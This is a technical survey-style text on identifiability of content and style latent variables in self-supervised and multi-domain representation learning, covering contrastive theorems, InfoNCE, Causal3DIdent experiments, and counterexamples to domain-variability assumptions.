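Paired views rule out rotations that mix content with style, because a correct content block must give both views the same code. In 2021, von Kügelgen and colleagues proved a version of this for nonlinear mixing. Earlier results on paired views assumed that the latent variables were independent and that any of them might change, and aimed to recover each one separately. The 2021 theorem shows that the variables that never change between views can be recovered as a block, even if they depend on one another and influence the style.

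### Augmentation as a change of style

In the model of paired views introduced earlier, the same g produces x from (c, s) and x̃ from (c, s̃). The joint density of content and style must be smooth and positive almost everywhere, but is otherwise unrestricted. An augmentation gives new values to a random subset A of the style variables and leaves the rest unchanged. The new values follow a density p(s̃_A | s_A) that may depend on the old ones. Augmentations used in practice also tend to change only some style variables. For example, a horizontal flip moves an object without changing its colours, while a colour distortion changes only the colours.

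Augmentation edits an image's pixels without access to its latent variables, so the model assumes that g could have produced each edited image from the original's content and some other style.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also give the model a causal reading. Content arises from random noise, c = f_c(u_c), and style arises from content and further noise, s = f_s(c, u_s). Content may influence style but not the reverse, since otherwise changing the style would change the content. An augmentation is a *counterfactual*, the picture that would have resulted if only the mechanism producing style had been different. To compute it, one keeps the original picture's noise u_c and u_s, replaces f_s with a mechanism that has some extra randomness, and applies g to the resulting content and style.

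For a photograph of a white hare in winter, the augmented copy might be a counterfactual showing the same hare with a brown coat. Searching the data for brown animals would return many other species, because coat colour and species are correlated. The augmented copy breaks this correlation within the pair, so the theorems do not need content and style to be independent.

### Three theorems

Three theorems guarantee that the learned content is ĉ = h(c) for an invertible function h. All three assume this model, a smooth and invertible g, and a known number k of content variables. They also require that every style variable has a positive probability of changing, and that its new values can fall anywhere in some neighbourhood of the old ones. The theorems differ in what the analyst trains and in what prevents *collapse*, where an encoder achieves perfect agreement by giving every image the same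 code.

| What the analyst trains | Requirement | What prevents collapse |
|---|---|---|
| A generative model of pairs | It has the same content–style structure and matches the joint density of x and x̃ | Its mixing function is invertible |
| An invertible encoder with n outputs | The first k outputs agree within every pair | The encoder loses no information |
| Any smooth encoder with k outputs between 0 and 1 | The outputs agree within every pair and have maximum entropy | The entropy term |

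The generative version has to model both images in full. The invertible encoder avoids this, but it restricts the analyst to special architectures, such as networks built entirely from invertible layers. The third version is closest to common practice. Its encoder e minimises

L(e) = E‖e(x) − e(x̃)‖² − H(e(x))

The first term, alignment, is the average squared distance between the codes of two paired views. The second term contains the differential entropy H, which measures how evenly the codes spread out. The uniform distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution on the unit cube, which is 0. Codes spread evenly over half the cube have entropy log ½, or about −0.69, and a constant code has entropy −∞.

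### Why every optimum ignores style

The proof of the third theorem begins by finding the lowest possible loss. Alignment cannot be negative and entropy cannot exceed 0, so the loss is at least 0. One encoder reaches this value by recovering c and then applying Darmois's ranking construction, which is also used to show that recovery from a single data set is impossible. The resulting code is uniform, and it is the same for both views because it depends only on c. Any encoder with the minimum loss must therefore give uniform codes that agree within almost every pair.

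Such an encoder also cannot use style. Write h(c, s) = e(g(c, s)) for the code as a function of the latent variables, and suppose that it changes with some style variable s_l at some point. Since h is smooth, at least one output strictly rises or falls as s_l moves through a short interval around that point, so values of s_l just above and just below it give different codes. By continuity, the codes also differ for all contents and styles close enough to these two settings. The augmentation process produces such pairs with positive probability, because it sometimes changes s_l and the new values can fall near the old ones. The encoder would then give the two views different codes with positive probability. This contradicts the minimum loss, so h depends on c alone.

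If an augmentation changes only some of the style variables, the two views share the rest, so such pairs fill only a thin slice of the space of all combinations (c, s, s̃). The proof works only if the region of disagreement overlaps this slice. It does, because the two settings in the argument differ only in s_l and therefore lie on the slice.

Nothing in this step depends on the number of style variables. Two views are enough for any number, whereas the argument from unpaired domains needs n_s + 1 domains to recover the style block. The step also rules out the style-dependent rotation directly. If the rotated codes of two views agree, then

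R(as)·c = R(as̃)·c

R(a(s − s̃))·c = c

If c is not zero, the second line holds only when a(s − s̃) is a whole number of full turns. When s̃ is drawn from a continuous density, this has probability zero unless a = 0.

The last step is to show that different contents get different codes. If h flattened the content space anywhere, probability would concentrate there and the density of the codes would be infinite. A uniform density rules this out, so h is invertible in a neighbourhood of every point. To show that h is invertible on the whole space, von Kügelgen and colleagues cite a proposition by Roland Zimmermann and colleagues, which requires positive, finite densities on simply connected spaces without boundary.

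These conditions appear too weak when there are two or more content variables. The encoder can map different contents to the same code without folding the content space, and if the overlapping layers thin out towards their edges, their densities can still add up to a uniform one. Requiring codes to approach the edge of the cube whenever contents approach the edge of the content space would close the gap. The other two theorems avoid the problem because they assume an invertible encoder or mixing function.

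### What the premises exclude

Nobody knows how many content variables photographs have. Suppose there are two and the encoder has one output. The rank of c₁ and the rank of c₁ + c₂ both reach the optimum, but each loses information. If the encoder has three outputs, functions of content alone cover only a two-dimensional surface in the cube, which has entropy −∞. The encoder therefore does better by also encoding some style, which spreads its outputs more widely but makes them differ somewhat between views. Von Kügelgen and colleagues saw both effects when they varied the number of outputs in simulations.

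The choice of augmentations determines which variables count as content, because content is defined as whatever never changes between the paired views. If no augmentation alters the colour of the lamp, the learned block will include that colour, even if the analyst intended it as style.

The condition on neighbourhoods also matters. A common augmentation rotates an image by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. This always changes an object's angle but not the remainder after dividing that angle by 90, so an encoder can keep the remainder and still give both views in every pair the same output. Changes that always occur together cause a similar problem. If enlarging a picture scales a cup and its shadow by the same factor, the ratio of their sizes stays fixed and counts as content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues warn that image augmentations tend to change several latent variables in a correlated way, which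 can violate this condition.

Researchers can choose augmentations with the conditions in mind, but they can't control pairs that arise naturally, such as two recordings of one event. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026), a review of methods for finding what several data sources share, points out that for such pairs the conditions are hypotheses about the data, which researchers have to defend case by case.

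### How InfoNCE approximates the objective

Entropy is hard to compute for a neural network's outputs, so contrastive methods use other images instead. The standard loss, InfoNCE, takes a batch of K pairs and trains the encoder to pick out the partner of each image from the K candidates. The other K − 1 candidates are called *negatives*. With squared distance as the measure of dissimilarity, the loss for image i is

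‖e(xᵢ) − e(x̃ᵢ)‖² + log Σⱼ exp(−‖e(xᵢ) − e(x̃ⱼ)‖²)

The first term is the alignment term. In the second, each exponential is close to 1 if candidate j has nearly the same code as image i and close to 0 if its code is far away. The sum divided by K is a smoothed estimate of how dense the codes are around e(xᵢ). The average log density is the negative of the entropy, so minimising this term spreads the codes out. Von Kügelgen and colleagues used K = 6,144 in their simulations, which makes the second term 8.7 if all codes coincide and close to 0 if they are all far apart.

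As the number of negatives grows, the sum becomes an exact average, but the smoothing remains. The exponential acts as a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 0.71, which is wide compared with the theorem's cube of side 1. The approximation to entropy is good only if the codes spread over a much larger range or the analyst narrows the blur by lowering the temperature setting.

Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, studied the limit of infinitely many negatives at a fixed temperature. Their latent variables lie on a sphere, and each pair shares some coordinates while the others vary. They proved that an encoder that preserves all distances never has the lowest loss, because slightly shrinking the varying (style) coordinates improves alignment at first order and reduces spread only at second order. They present this as a failure because they want to recover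 the geometry of the whole latent space, but shrinking the style coordinates brings an encoder closer to isolating content.

In experiments with three latent coordinates, one of them fixed within pairs, a general-purpose network explained only 5% to 13% of the variation in the coordinates for three of the five mixing functions. When all coordinates varied, it explained at least 99%. The test measures how well all three coordinates can be predicted linearly from the codes, so even a perfect content encoder could explain at most 33%, because the fixed coordinate accounts for a third of the variation. The test also departs from the theorem's premise about dimension, because the codes lie on a two-dimensional surface and there is only one content variable. Encoders designed to invert the particular mixing function explained 88% or more with the same loss, so the architecture can matter as much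 as the objective.

The infinite-sample limit also does not account for how hard it is to estimate entropy from a finite sample. *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance* (Mikulasch and Zenke, 2026) compared several entropy estimators on simulated sequences in which the shared variables drift over time. One was a kernel density estimator, which the paper relates to SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method based on InfoNCE. Another works with the gradient of the entropy. Both are exact with infinitely many samples, but when the number of shared variables rose from five to twenty, the share of variation recovered by the kernel density estimator fell from 0.83 to 0.44, while the share recovered by the gradient estimator stayed at 0.99.

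### Experiments with known latent variables

To test the third theorem, von Kügelgen and colleagues simulated five content and five style variables, mixed them with a three-layer neural network, and trained an encoder with five outputs using InfoNCE. They then used a flexible regression to predict the true variables from those outputs. They scored the predictions by R², the share of variation that the regression explains, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

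| Chance that each style variable changes | Dependence within blocks | Content influences style | R² for content | R² for style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | no | no | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 0.75 | no | no | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | yes | no | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | yes | yes | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The encoder recovered the content almost perfectly in every setting, although the mixing network had kinks and so was not strictly smooth. Dependence raised the style scores, partly because it makes style predictable from content alone. Linear regression predicted the content nearly as well, with scores from 0.97 to 1.00. The learned function h was therefore close to linear, which the theorem does not guarantee.

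Von Kügelgen and colleagues also ran a harder test on images. They built Causal3DIdent, a set of rendered scenes that each show one of seven objects, such as a teapot, a hare or a dragon, under a coloured spotlight. Ten continuous variables describe the object's position, rotation and hue, the spotlight's position and hue, and the background's hue. The object's position, rotation and hue depend on its class. The researchers trained encoders with eight outputs, either applying ordinary image augmentations or changing chosen latent variables directly and using the rendered image closest to the new values. The table gives the accuracy for class and R² for the other variables.

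| How the views differ | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
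| Direct change of hues | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Direct change of positions | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Colour distortion does not change an object's class, so class should be part of the content. Yet the encoder's accuracy on class was only 0.42, compared with 1.00 when the researchers changed the hues directly. They suggest that the distortion produces images that g cannot. In the rendered scenes each hue is a single number, but distorted images contain richer combinations of colours. These add new features, and the encoder may use any that stay the same across views instead of class.

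With small crops alone, accuracy was 0.14, no better than guessing among seven classes. The encoder kept only the background hue, which cropping does not change and which is enough to tell many images apart. This code contains no style, but it leaves out content that an optimal encoder would keep, according to the theorem. Adding colour distortion made the background hue useless for matching views, and accuracy rose to 1.00.

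The table does not fully support von Kügelgen and colleagues' conclusion that crops and colour distortion together isolate class as the only content variable. Spotlight position is independent of class, yet it scored 0.93 with small crops and colour distortion. It scored 0.00 with small crops alone, so a low score does not prove that an augmentation has turned a variable into style. The encoder may have found an easier way to match the views.

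Some content also disappeared when the researchers changed the latent variables directly. When they changed the hues, one coordinate of the object's position scored only 0.15 in the final output, compared with 0.88 in the layer before, although it was the same in both views. They attribute this drop to the limited number of negatives. Once an encoder can tell all the images in a batch apart, encoding more content hardly lowers the training loss.

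These results make it difficult to design an augmentation around one chosen factor. Turning the whole image, for example, changes an object's position as well as its rotation, and the encoder identified the class only 33% of the time. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, trained a similar encoder on Causal3DIdent with random changes of colour alone and reached a class accuracy of 0.90, so the figure of 0.42 depends on training details as well as on the augmentation. In medical imaging, where von Kügelgen and colleagues advise particular care, a colour distortion could remove the sign that a doctor looks for.

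They found a similar pattern in over a million real images of objects moved by a robotic arm. The code predicted background colour with an R² of 1.00 when trained with cropping and 0.09 when trained with colour distortion. The object's shape scored close to zero with every augmentation, but the images were small, and even a network trained on the correct shapes reached only 0.25.

### When the content drifts between views

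The theorems require the content to be exactly equal in both views. If an augmentation shifts every latent variable even slightly, nothing counts as content. Rusak and colleagues argue that this case is more realistic, since strong crops change some variables drastically and blurring changes others moderately. They replace the two blocks with a model in which each latent variable changes by its own typical amount, and they add a trainable weight for each output to InfoNCE. In their model, the new loss recovers all latent variables up to rotations among those that change by the same amount.

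On Causal3DIdent with direct changes to the latent variables, the new loss raised the average R² from 0.24 to 0.94, and class accuracy stayed at 1.00. With ordinary image augmentations, R² rose only from 0.51 to 0.65, and accuracy fell to 0.84. Rusak and colleagues attribute the difference to the augmentations, because the changes they cause in the latent variables do not follow the distribution that the loss assumes. On images of handwritten digits, the distribution of these changes sometimes had two separate peaks.

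Drift can also make recovery more precise. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, studied a training method that rewards agreement between views and pushes the codes towards a standard Gaussian distribution. Their latent variables are independent standard Gaussians, and all of them drift in the same way:

z̃ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)·η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ lies between 0 and 1. They proved that the optimal code is a rotation of z, possibly with a reflection. To see why, split each output into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The part of degree d has a correlation of ρᵈ between the two views. With ρ = 0.9, this is 0.9 for the linear part, 0.81 for the quadratic and 0.73 for the cubic, so any nonlinearity reduces agreement.

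If ρ were exactly 1, all parts would agree perfectly and nothing would favour a linear code, so exactly shared content can be recovered only up to an arbitrary invertible function. The error bound of Klindt and colleagues loosens gradually as ρ approaches 1. Its main term is δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)), where δ is the amount by which training misses the best possible alignment. For δ = 0.01, this term is 0.06 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.51 at ρ = 0.99.

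The model of Klindt and colleagues has no separate style block, but Mikulasch and Zenke combine drifting content with style that is private to each view. Private here means that once the content of a view is known, the other view gives no further information about its style. In their model, if the content varies around its predicted value with Gaussian noise and training reaches the optimum, the true content is a linear function of the code plus a constant. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) contains a similar result for models without private style. Linear recovery is more precise than what the 2021 theorems guarantee, but it requires an assumption about the noise, whereas those theorems allow content of almost any distribution. The encoder's output dimension is a problem for both approaches. In Mikulasch and Zenke's model, an encoder with more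 outputs than content variables may keep some style in the extra outputs.

Even a linear function of the content can mix its variables. To separate them, Smith (2026), in *Variance Fingerprints*, proposes recording the strength of the augmentations for each source image. If the size of each content variable's fluctuations depends differently on these strengths, and the fluctuations are Gaussian, the differences identify each variable separately.

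## Can content be recovered from unpaired domains?

Without matched pairs, a learner cannot check whether a photographed cup and a drawn cup of the same shape get the same code. It can only compare the distributions of codes across domains. Content is still block-identifiable according to several theorems, but they all rely on the same assumption about how the domains differ. No finite collection of domains satisfies that assumption when the style variables have densities.

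### The domain variability assumption

In the model of Kong and colleagues, content has the same density p(c) in every domain. Style is s = f_u(s̃), where s̃ has the same distribution everywhere and the domain u changes each of its coordinates through a monotonic function. The learned model has the same structure and reproduces the density of x in every domain. Their theorem on content makes three assumptions:

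1. The latent density p(z | u) is smooth and positive.
2. Given u, all latent variables are independent of one another.
3. *Domain variability*: let A be any set of latent values that has positive probability in every domain and does not have the form B × 𝒮, where B is a set of contents and 𝒮 is the set of all styles. Then there are two domains u₁ and u₂ with P(z ∈ A | u₁) ≠ P(z ∈ A | u₂).

The conclusion is that ĉ = h(c) for an invertible function h.

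Sets of the form B × 𝒮, such as "cups wider than ten centimetres, in any light", depend on content alone. They have the same probability in every domain because the distribution of content never changes, so the assumption has to exempt them. It requires the probability of every other set, such as "wide cups in red light", to differ between at least two domains. The pair of domains may vary from set to set.

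The proof is by contradiction. Let A be the set of true latent values (c, s) that the model encodes into a small ball of learned contents. Learned content has the same distribution in every domain, so A has the same probability in every domain. If ĉ depended on style, then for some ball A would not have the form B × 𝒮. Kong and colleagues split such an A into a part containing the contents that belong to it whatever the style, and a remainder. The first part has the same probability in every domain, so the remainder must too, which contradicts domain variability. Hence ĉ depends only on c, and h is invertible because the whole model is.

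Kong and colleagues justify the assumption informally. They call the chance of finding a set with equal probability in all domains "very slim" when there are many domains and their distributions differ enough. Li and colleagues use the same assumption to recover a fixed block while three other blocks change.

### Two domains and unknown dimensions

Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains*, keep domain variability but need much less independence. Writing s⁽ⁿ⁾ for the style in domain n, they assume only *block independence*:

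p(c, s⁽¹⁾, …, s⁽ᴺ⁾) = p(c) · p(s⁽¹⁾) · … · p(s⁽ᴺ⁾)

Content variables may depend on one another, and so may style variables. The learner looks for an encoder that gives different data points different codes. The learned content ĉ must have the same distribution in every domain, and within each domain it must be independent of the learned style ŝ. Shrestha and Fu prove that if the analyst knows the sizes of both blocks, ĉ is an invertible function of the true content c, and ŝ is an invertible function of the true style s. Their theorem allows as few as two domains, the usual number in image translation, whereas Kong and colleagues need 2n_s + 1 domains to recover the style variables.

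A second theorem covers the case where the sizes of the content and style blocks are unknown. If the analyst reserves too many outputs for style, the encoder can put everything there and output a constant as content. A constant has the same distribution in every domain and is independent of any style, so this solution meets both constraints. Shrestha and Fu exclude it with a sparsity objective, choosing among the encoders that meet the constraints one that uses as few style outputs as possible. Suppose the true model has two content variables and one style variable, and the analyst reserves four outputs for content and five for style. One style output can hold the style, and moving any content into the style block would require more. With this objective, both blocks are recoverable if the reserved sizes are at least as large as the true ones and the latent densities are positive and finite.

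### Why the assumption fails

Let style be a single number with distribution N(0, 1) in domain A and N(1, 1) in domain B. The two densities are mirror images around ½, so the interval from 0 to 1 has probability 0.341 in both. The set "any content, style between 0 and 1" therefore has the same probability in both domains, although it does not have the form B × 𝒮, so domain variability does not hold for these two domains.

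In a third domain with distribution N(−1, 1), this interval has a different probability than in the first two. But the set of styles with 0.5 < |s| < 1.81 has probability 0.547 in all three domains.

Such a set exists for any finite number of domains. For each set E of styles, list its probabilities in the N domains. Lyapunov's convexity theorem, which applies to distributions without point masses, implies that these lists form a convex set, so if two lists occur, every list on the line segment between them also occurs. The empty set gives (0, …, 0) and the set of all styles gives (1, …, 1), so some E gives (½, …, ½). The set "any content, style in E" then has probability ½ in every domain, which violates the assumption. The argument requires only that style have a density in each domain. It holds however strongly the domains differ, and whether or not style depends on content.

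When content and style are independent, even infinitely many domains do not help. Suppose content is a single number with median zero, and let A contain all points where c and s have the same sign. For a positive s, half of all contents belong to A, and for a negative s the other half do. More generally, let B(s) be a set of contents that changes with s but always has the same probability q. Then

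P(c ∈ B(s) | u) = ∫ q · p(s | u) ds = q

for every domain u, whatever its style distribution.

The assumptions of Kong and colleagues therefore contradict each other, because conditional independence implies that sets of this kind exist, while domain variability requires that none do. No model with at least one content and one style variable meets the premises of their theorem on content, so the theorem is only vacuously true for such models. The same holds for both theorems of Shrestha and Fu, because block independence is enough to construct these sets.

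### The rotation meets every other condition

The theorem's premises are impossible to satisfy, and its conclusion is also false when content has two dimensions. The style-dependent rotation ĉ = R(as)·c, with ŝ = s, is a counterexample.

Let c₁ and c₂ be independent standard Gaussians, the same in every domain, and let style be a single independent variable with distribution N(0, 1) in domain A, N(1, 1) in domain B and N(0, 4) in domain C. As shown earlier, the rotated model's latent density in domain u has the same form as the true one:

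p(ĉ₁) · p(ĉ₂) · p(ŝ | u)

The requirements can now be checked one by one:

| Requirement | In this example |
|---|---|
| Smooth, positive latent density | Holds, because every factor is Gaussian |
| Conditional independence | Holds, because the density is a product of functions of ĉ₁, ĉ₂ and ŝ |
| Same content distribution in every domain | Holds, because u appears only in the style factor |
| Exact fit to the data in every domain | Holds, because the model's mixing function undoes the rotation before applying g |
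| Sufficient variability of style | Holds with 2n_s + 1 = 3 domains |
| Domain variability | Fails, as it does for every independent content and style |

The example satisfies the sufficient variability condition. The first and second derivatives of the log style density differ from those in domain A by (1, 0) in domain B and (0.75s, 0.75) in domain C, and these two vectors are linearly independent at every s. The theorem on style therefore applies, and the rotated model recovers the style. It does not recover the content, because ĉ still rotates as the style changes.

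The proof's argument fails for sets such as the learned contents with ĉ₁ > 1 when a = π/2. These come from true contents with c₁ > 1 at s = 0, c₂ < −1 at s = 1, and c₁ < −1 at s = 2. The region of true contents rotates with the style, but its probability is always 0.159. The set that collects these regions across styles therefore has probability 0.159 in all three domains, and would keep that probability however many domains were added.

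The rotation also satisfies both of Shrestha and Fu's constraints. It uses one style output, the fewest that can hold the style, so the sparsity objective does not rule it out either.

The counterexample does not require the content variables to be Gaussian or independent of one another. A model can make them independent with Darmois's ranking construction, apply the rotated-Gaussian map with an angle set by style, and then undo the ranking. Under mild smoothness conditions, this gives a wrong model for every content block of two or more dimensions that is independent of style, and adding more domains cannot rule it out.

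With only two domains, recovery can also fail even for one-dimensional content if style has two or more variables. When the style variables are Gaussian and only their means differ between the domains, some combination of them has the same distribution in both. As in the earlier example of three means on a line, an encoder can output this combination as content and place the true content in the style block, while still satisfying distribution matching and block independence.

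Kong and colleagues tested their theorems on simulated data with two standard Gaussian content variables, the case in which the rotation fits perfectly. The R² for content still rose to 0.85 with nine domains. Something other than fit to the data must explain why training led to the true content rather than a rotated version, perhaps a bias in the network or the training procedure toward simpler functions.

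Class labels can also remove some of the ambiguity. Kong and colleagues have labels in every domain except the target domain, and their classifier takes as input ĉ and s̃, the style with the domain's influence removed. In the rotated model, the true content is R(−aŝ)·ĉ, which depends on the style s itself, so the same ĉ and s̃ correspond to different true contents in different domains. If the class depends on the direction of c, no single classifier fits all the labelled domains, and a learner can reject the rotation. However, the theorem on content does not use labels, and labels don't help with content that is unrelated to the class.

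### Published forms of the counterexample

*Equilibrium Causal Games* (Dadgostari and Nazemi, 2026) proves a closely related result for power grids, markets and other systems that settle into an equilibrium and that an analyst observes through unknown sensors. When two blocks are independent, a twist of one block by the other can be undetectable. The twisted block must be Gaussian, with the same spread in every direction, and have at least two dimensions. Labelled environments do not reveal the twist if they preserve the symmetries it uses. The result also requires the second block to be symmetric, whereas the calculation above works for any style distribution.

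The general idea behind this objection is older. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025), drawing on Buchholz and colleagues, lists Darmois's construction and maps that preserve a probability distribution as standard reasons why nonlinear ICA fails. There appears to be no published correction of Kong and colleagues' theorem on content, nor a reply from them to the objection. Shrestha and Fu call domain variability a standard condition, and a 2026 paper on orthogonal content and style uses it again.

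Dadgostari and Nazemi also prove that independent blocks are recoverable if each environment changes the distribution of one block, every block changes in enough different ways, and no block splits into smaller ones that fit the same pattern. This suggests a way to recover content, but content would then have to change in some domains too. Suppose a further domain moves the mean of c from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and leaves the style alone. The mean of the rotated content then depends on the style, so ĉ and ŝ are no longer independent and the learner can reject the rotation. The learner can't reject it using a domain that only widens the content distribution equally in all directions.

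### Weaker versions of the assumption

The proof of Kong and colleagues needs domain variability only for sets that a smooth, invertible model produces when it encodes latent values into a ball. This restriction removes the first counterexamples, since no such model has to produce the set "any content, style in E". But the rotation is a smooth, invertible model, and the sets it produces have equal probability in every domain, so the weaker assumption still fails for independent content of two or more dimensions. The weaker assumption also comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it rules out the models that the theorem is supposed to exclude.

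This also means that bad sets can't be dismissed as rare. A set chosen without regard to the domains will usually have a different probability in each, but training selects for models whose learned content has the same distribution in every domain, and so favours exactly the models whose sets have equal probabilities.

Restricting the mixing function can weaken the required assumption enough that real domains satisfy it. Shrestha and Fu describe an earlier theorem for linear mixing, which Subash Timilsina and others published in 2024. Its variability condition concerns only slanted slabs, the kind of set that a linear encoder can produce. With one content variable c, one style variable s and a shared linear mixing function, learned content has the form ĉ = αc + βs. If the mean of s is 0 in one domain and 1 in the other, the mean of ĉ differs between them by β, so matching the distributions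 forces β to be zero. The interval from 0 to 1, which violated the general assumption, is allowed here because the condition only requires some rescaled copy of each slab to have different probabilities in the two domains. With the style distributions N(0, 1) and N(1, 1), for example, the interval from 0 to 2 has probability 0.477 in one domain and 0.683 in the other. The full theorem allows each domain its own mixing matrix and adds conditions on the shape of the content distribution.

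In *Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning via Weak Distributional Invariances*, Ahuja, Mansouri and Wang (2023) require only that some properties of the content's distribution, such as its range or variance, stay the same across domains. They prove in several settings that an autoencoder can separate the stable variables from the rest. With an unrestricted smooth mixing function, such constraints cannot exclude the rotation, because it preserves the entire distribution of content. Such a guarantee therefore also needs restrictions on the mixing function or the latent variables.

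### Content with a single dimension

One-dimensional content cannot be rotated. Suppose that content is a single number independent of style, that the learned content and style are also independent, and that the domains vary enough to recover the style block, which requires n_s + 1 domains. Fixing s then also fixes ŝ. With s fixed, the map from c to ĉ is a continuous, invertible function on a line, so it is either increasing everywhere or decreasing everywhere.

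Let F(c) be the share of contents below c, and F̂(ĉ) the share of learned contents below ĉ. Independence means that neither share depends on the style. A rising map preserves ranks and a falling map reverses them, so the only two possibilities are

F̂(ĉ) = F(c) or F̂(ĉ) = 1 − F(c)

Neither formula contains s, so the map could depend on style only by switching between the two formulas, which it cannot do continuously. Hence ĉ = h(c), and the argument does not use domain variability. With one content and one style variable, two domains can be enough, as Shrestha and Fu's theorem guarantees. Gaussian styles with equal variances and different means are an example.

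The argument needs a style space without gaps. If photographs have styles between 0 and 1 and sketches have styles between 3 and 4, a model can use the rising map for photographs and the falling one for sketches, which is the sign flip between two folders described earlier. A similar continuity argument applies to discrete content, such as the identity of a digit. If the learned content is also discrete, it cannot change as the style varies continuously. The theorems discussed here do not cover this case because they assume continuous content, but the argument may help explain why methods based on unpaired domains often preserve an object's class.

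### Content and style at right angles

Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence*, replace statistical independence with a condition on the mixing function. Write J_c for the columns of the Jacobian of g that belong to content and J_s for those that belong to style. *Differential independence* requires

J_cᵀ · J_s = 0

at every point. Any small change of content then moves the data at right angles to any small change of style.

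As an example of the condition, suppose the style s is the brightness of a picture. Let x = s·f(c), where f(c) is the picture at unit brightness. Changing the brightness moves x along f(c), and changing the content moves it along the derivative of f. These directions are perpendicular if the sum of squared pixel values in f(c) does not change with content. Sliding a white cup sideways across a black background keeps this sum constant as long as the whole cup stays in the frame, but enlarging the cup increases the sum because it adds bright pixels.

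The abstract of *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* in the ICML 2026 programme calls this "a weaker structural condition" than those of earlier work. But neither orthogonality nor independence implies the other. If x = (c, s), content and style are orthogonal even when they are strongly dependent, and if x = (c + s, s), they are not orthogonal even when they are independent. Orthogonality also depends on the units of the data. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but doubling the scale of the first measurement changes them to (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are not.

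In Timilsina and colleagues' theorem, the learned model is invertible, matches the data in every domain, and has orthogonal content and style directions. Under domain variability, the learned content is an invertible function of the true content, ĉ = γ(c). If the true mixing function is also orthogonal and J_s has full rank, the learned style is an invertible function of the true style, ŝ = δ(s). The theorem allows content and style to depend on each other.

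The proof takes the result on content from Shrestha and Fu and uses orthogonality only for style. Once ĉ = γ(c) is known, the learned style is some function δ(c, s), and the two models agree on every data point:

g(c, s) = ĝ(γ(c), δ(c, s))

Differentiating with respect to s shows that the true and learned style directions span the same space. Differentiating with respect to c gives a learned-style term and a learned-content term on the right. Projecting both sides onto the style directions removes J_c on the left and the learned-content term on the right, because both are orthogonal to those directions. This leaves only the learned-style term, so c must have no effect on the learned style.

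Real mixing functions will be orthogonal only approximately. Suppose every angle between a content direction and a style direction is at least 90° − ξ. Timilsina and colleagues prove that

‖∂ŝ/∂c‖ ≤ sin ξ · ‖J_c‖ / σ_min(Ĵ_s)

where Ĵ_s holds the learned model's style columns and σ_min is its smallest singular value, the least distance that a unit step in learned style can move the data. For ξ = 5°, ‖J_c‖ = 2 and σ_min = 0.5, the bound is 0.35, so a small change in content shifts the learned style by at most 0.35 times its size. The bound presupposes that a model with exactly orthogonal blocks can still fit the data. Timilsina and colleagues add that inexact orthogonality "does not affect content learning", but this follows only because domain variability has already settled the content.

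### Orthogonality without domain variability

Although the theorem does not use orthogonality for content, orthogonality does exclude the style-dependent rotation. The rotated model has the mixing function ĝ(ĉ, ŝ) = g(R(−aŝ)·ĉ, ŝ). Let Q be the rotation by 90 degrees. The derivatives of ĝ are

∂ĝ/∂ŝ = J_s − a · J_c · Q · c

∂ĝ/∂ĉ = J_c · R(−aŝ)

If the true model is orthogonal, J_cᵀJ_s is zero, and the product of the second derivative, transposed, with the first is

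−a · R(aŝ) · J_cᵀJ_c · Q · c

The matrix J_cᵀJ_c is invertible, so this is zero only if a = 0 or c = 0. For x = (c₁, c₂, s), with c = (1, 0) and a = π/2, a small increase in ŝ moves the data along (0, −1.57, 1). This direction has a component in the content plane, so the model violates the constraint.

Orthogonality does not exclude every leak, however. Let x = (c, s), with c standard Gaussian and independent of s, and let s have distribution N(0, 1) in one domain and N(1, 1) in the other. With t = s − ½, consider the learned variables

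ĉ = c + t²/2 and ŝ = t · exp(−c)

Their gradients with respect to c and s are (1, t) and exp(−c)·(−t, 1), which are perpendicular. In two dimensions, this makes the learned content and style directions perpendicular as well. The map is also invertible. Substituting t = ŝ·exp(c) into the first equation gives ĉ = c + ŝ²·exp(2c)/2. The right-hand side strictly increases with c, so each pair (ĉ, ŝ) determines c and then t. Because t has mean −½ in one domain and ½ in the other, t² has the same distribution in both, and so does ĉ. The model therefore meets every constraint that Timilsina and colleagues impose on the learner, yet when c = 0, its learned content is 0 at s = 0.5 and 2 at s = 2.5.

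The learned content and style in this model depend on each other, which the theorem permits. Requiring independence would exclude the model, by the argument for one-dimensional content, so relaxing independence allows a new kind of leakage between content and style. The example relies on the mirror symmetry of two domains and does not show what happens with more than two. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026), which aims to recover single variables, describes a geometric assumption on the mixing function that leaves only one constant rotation undetermined. Orthogonality between two blocks leaves more undetermined, since the map above bends the latent space by an amount that varies from point to point.

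Orthogonality can replace domain variability if the style block is known first. Suppose that content and style are independent in both the true and the learned model, and that n_s + 1 domains vary sufficiently. Then s = ψ(ŝ) for an invertible ψ, as derived earlier, while the true content may still depend on both learned blocks, c = k(ĉ, ŝ). The learned mixing function is g(k(ĉ, ŝ), ψ(ŝ)). If both models are orthogonal, multiplying its content and style derivatives gives

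(∂k/∂ĉ)ᵀ · J_cᵀJ_c · (∂k/∂ŝ) = 0

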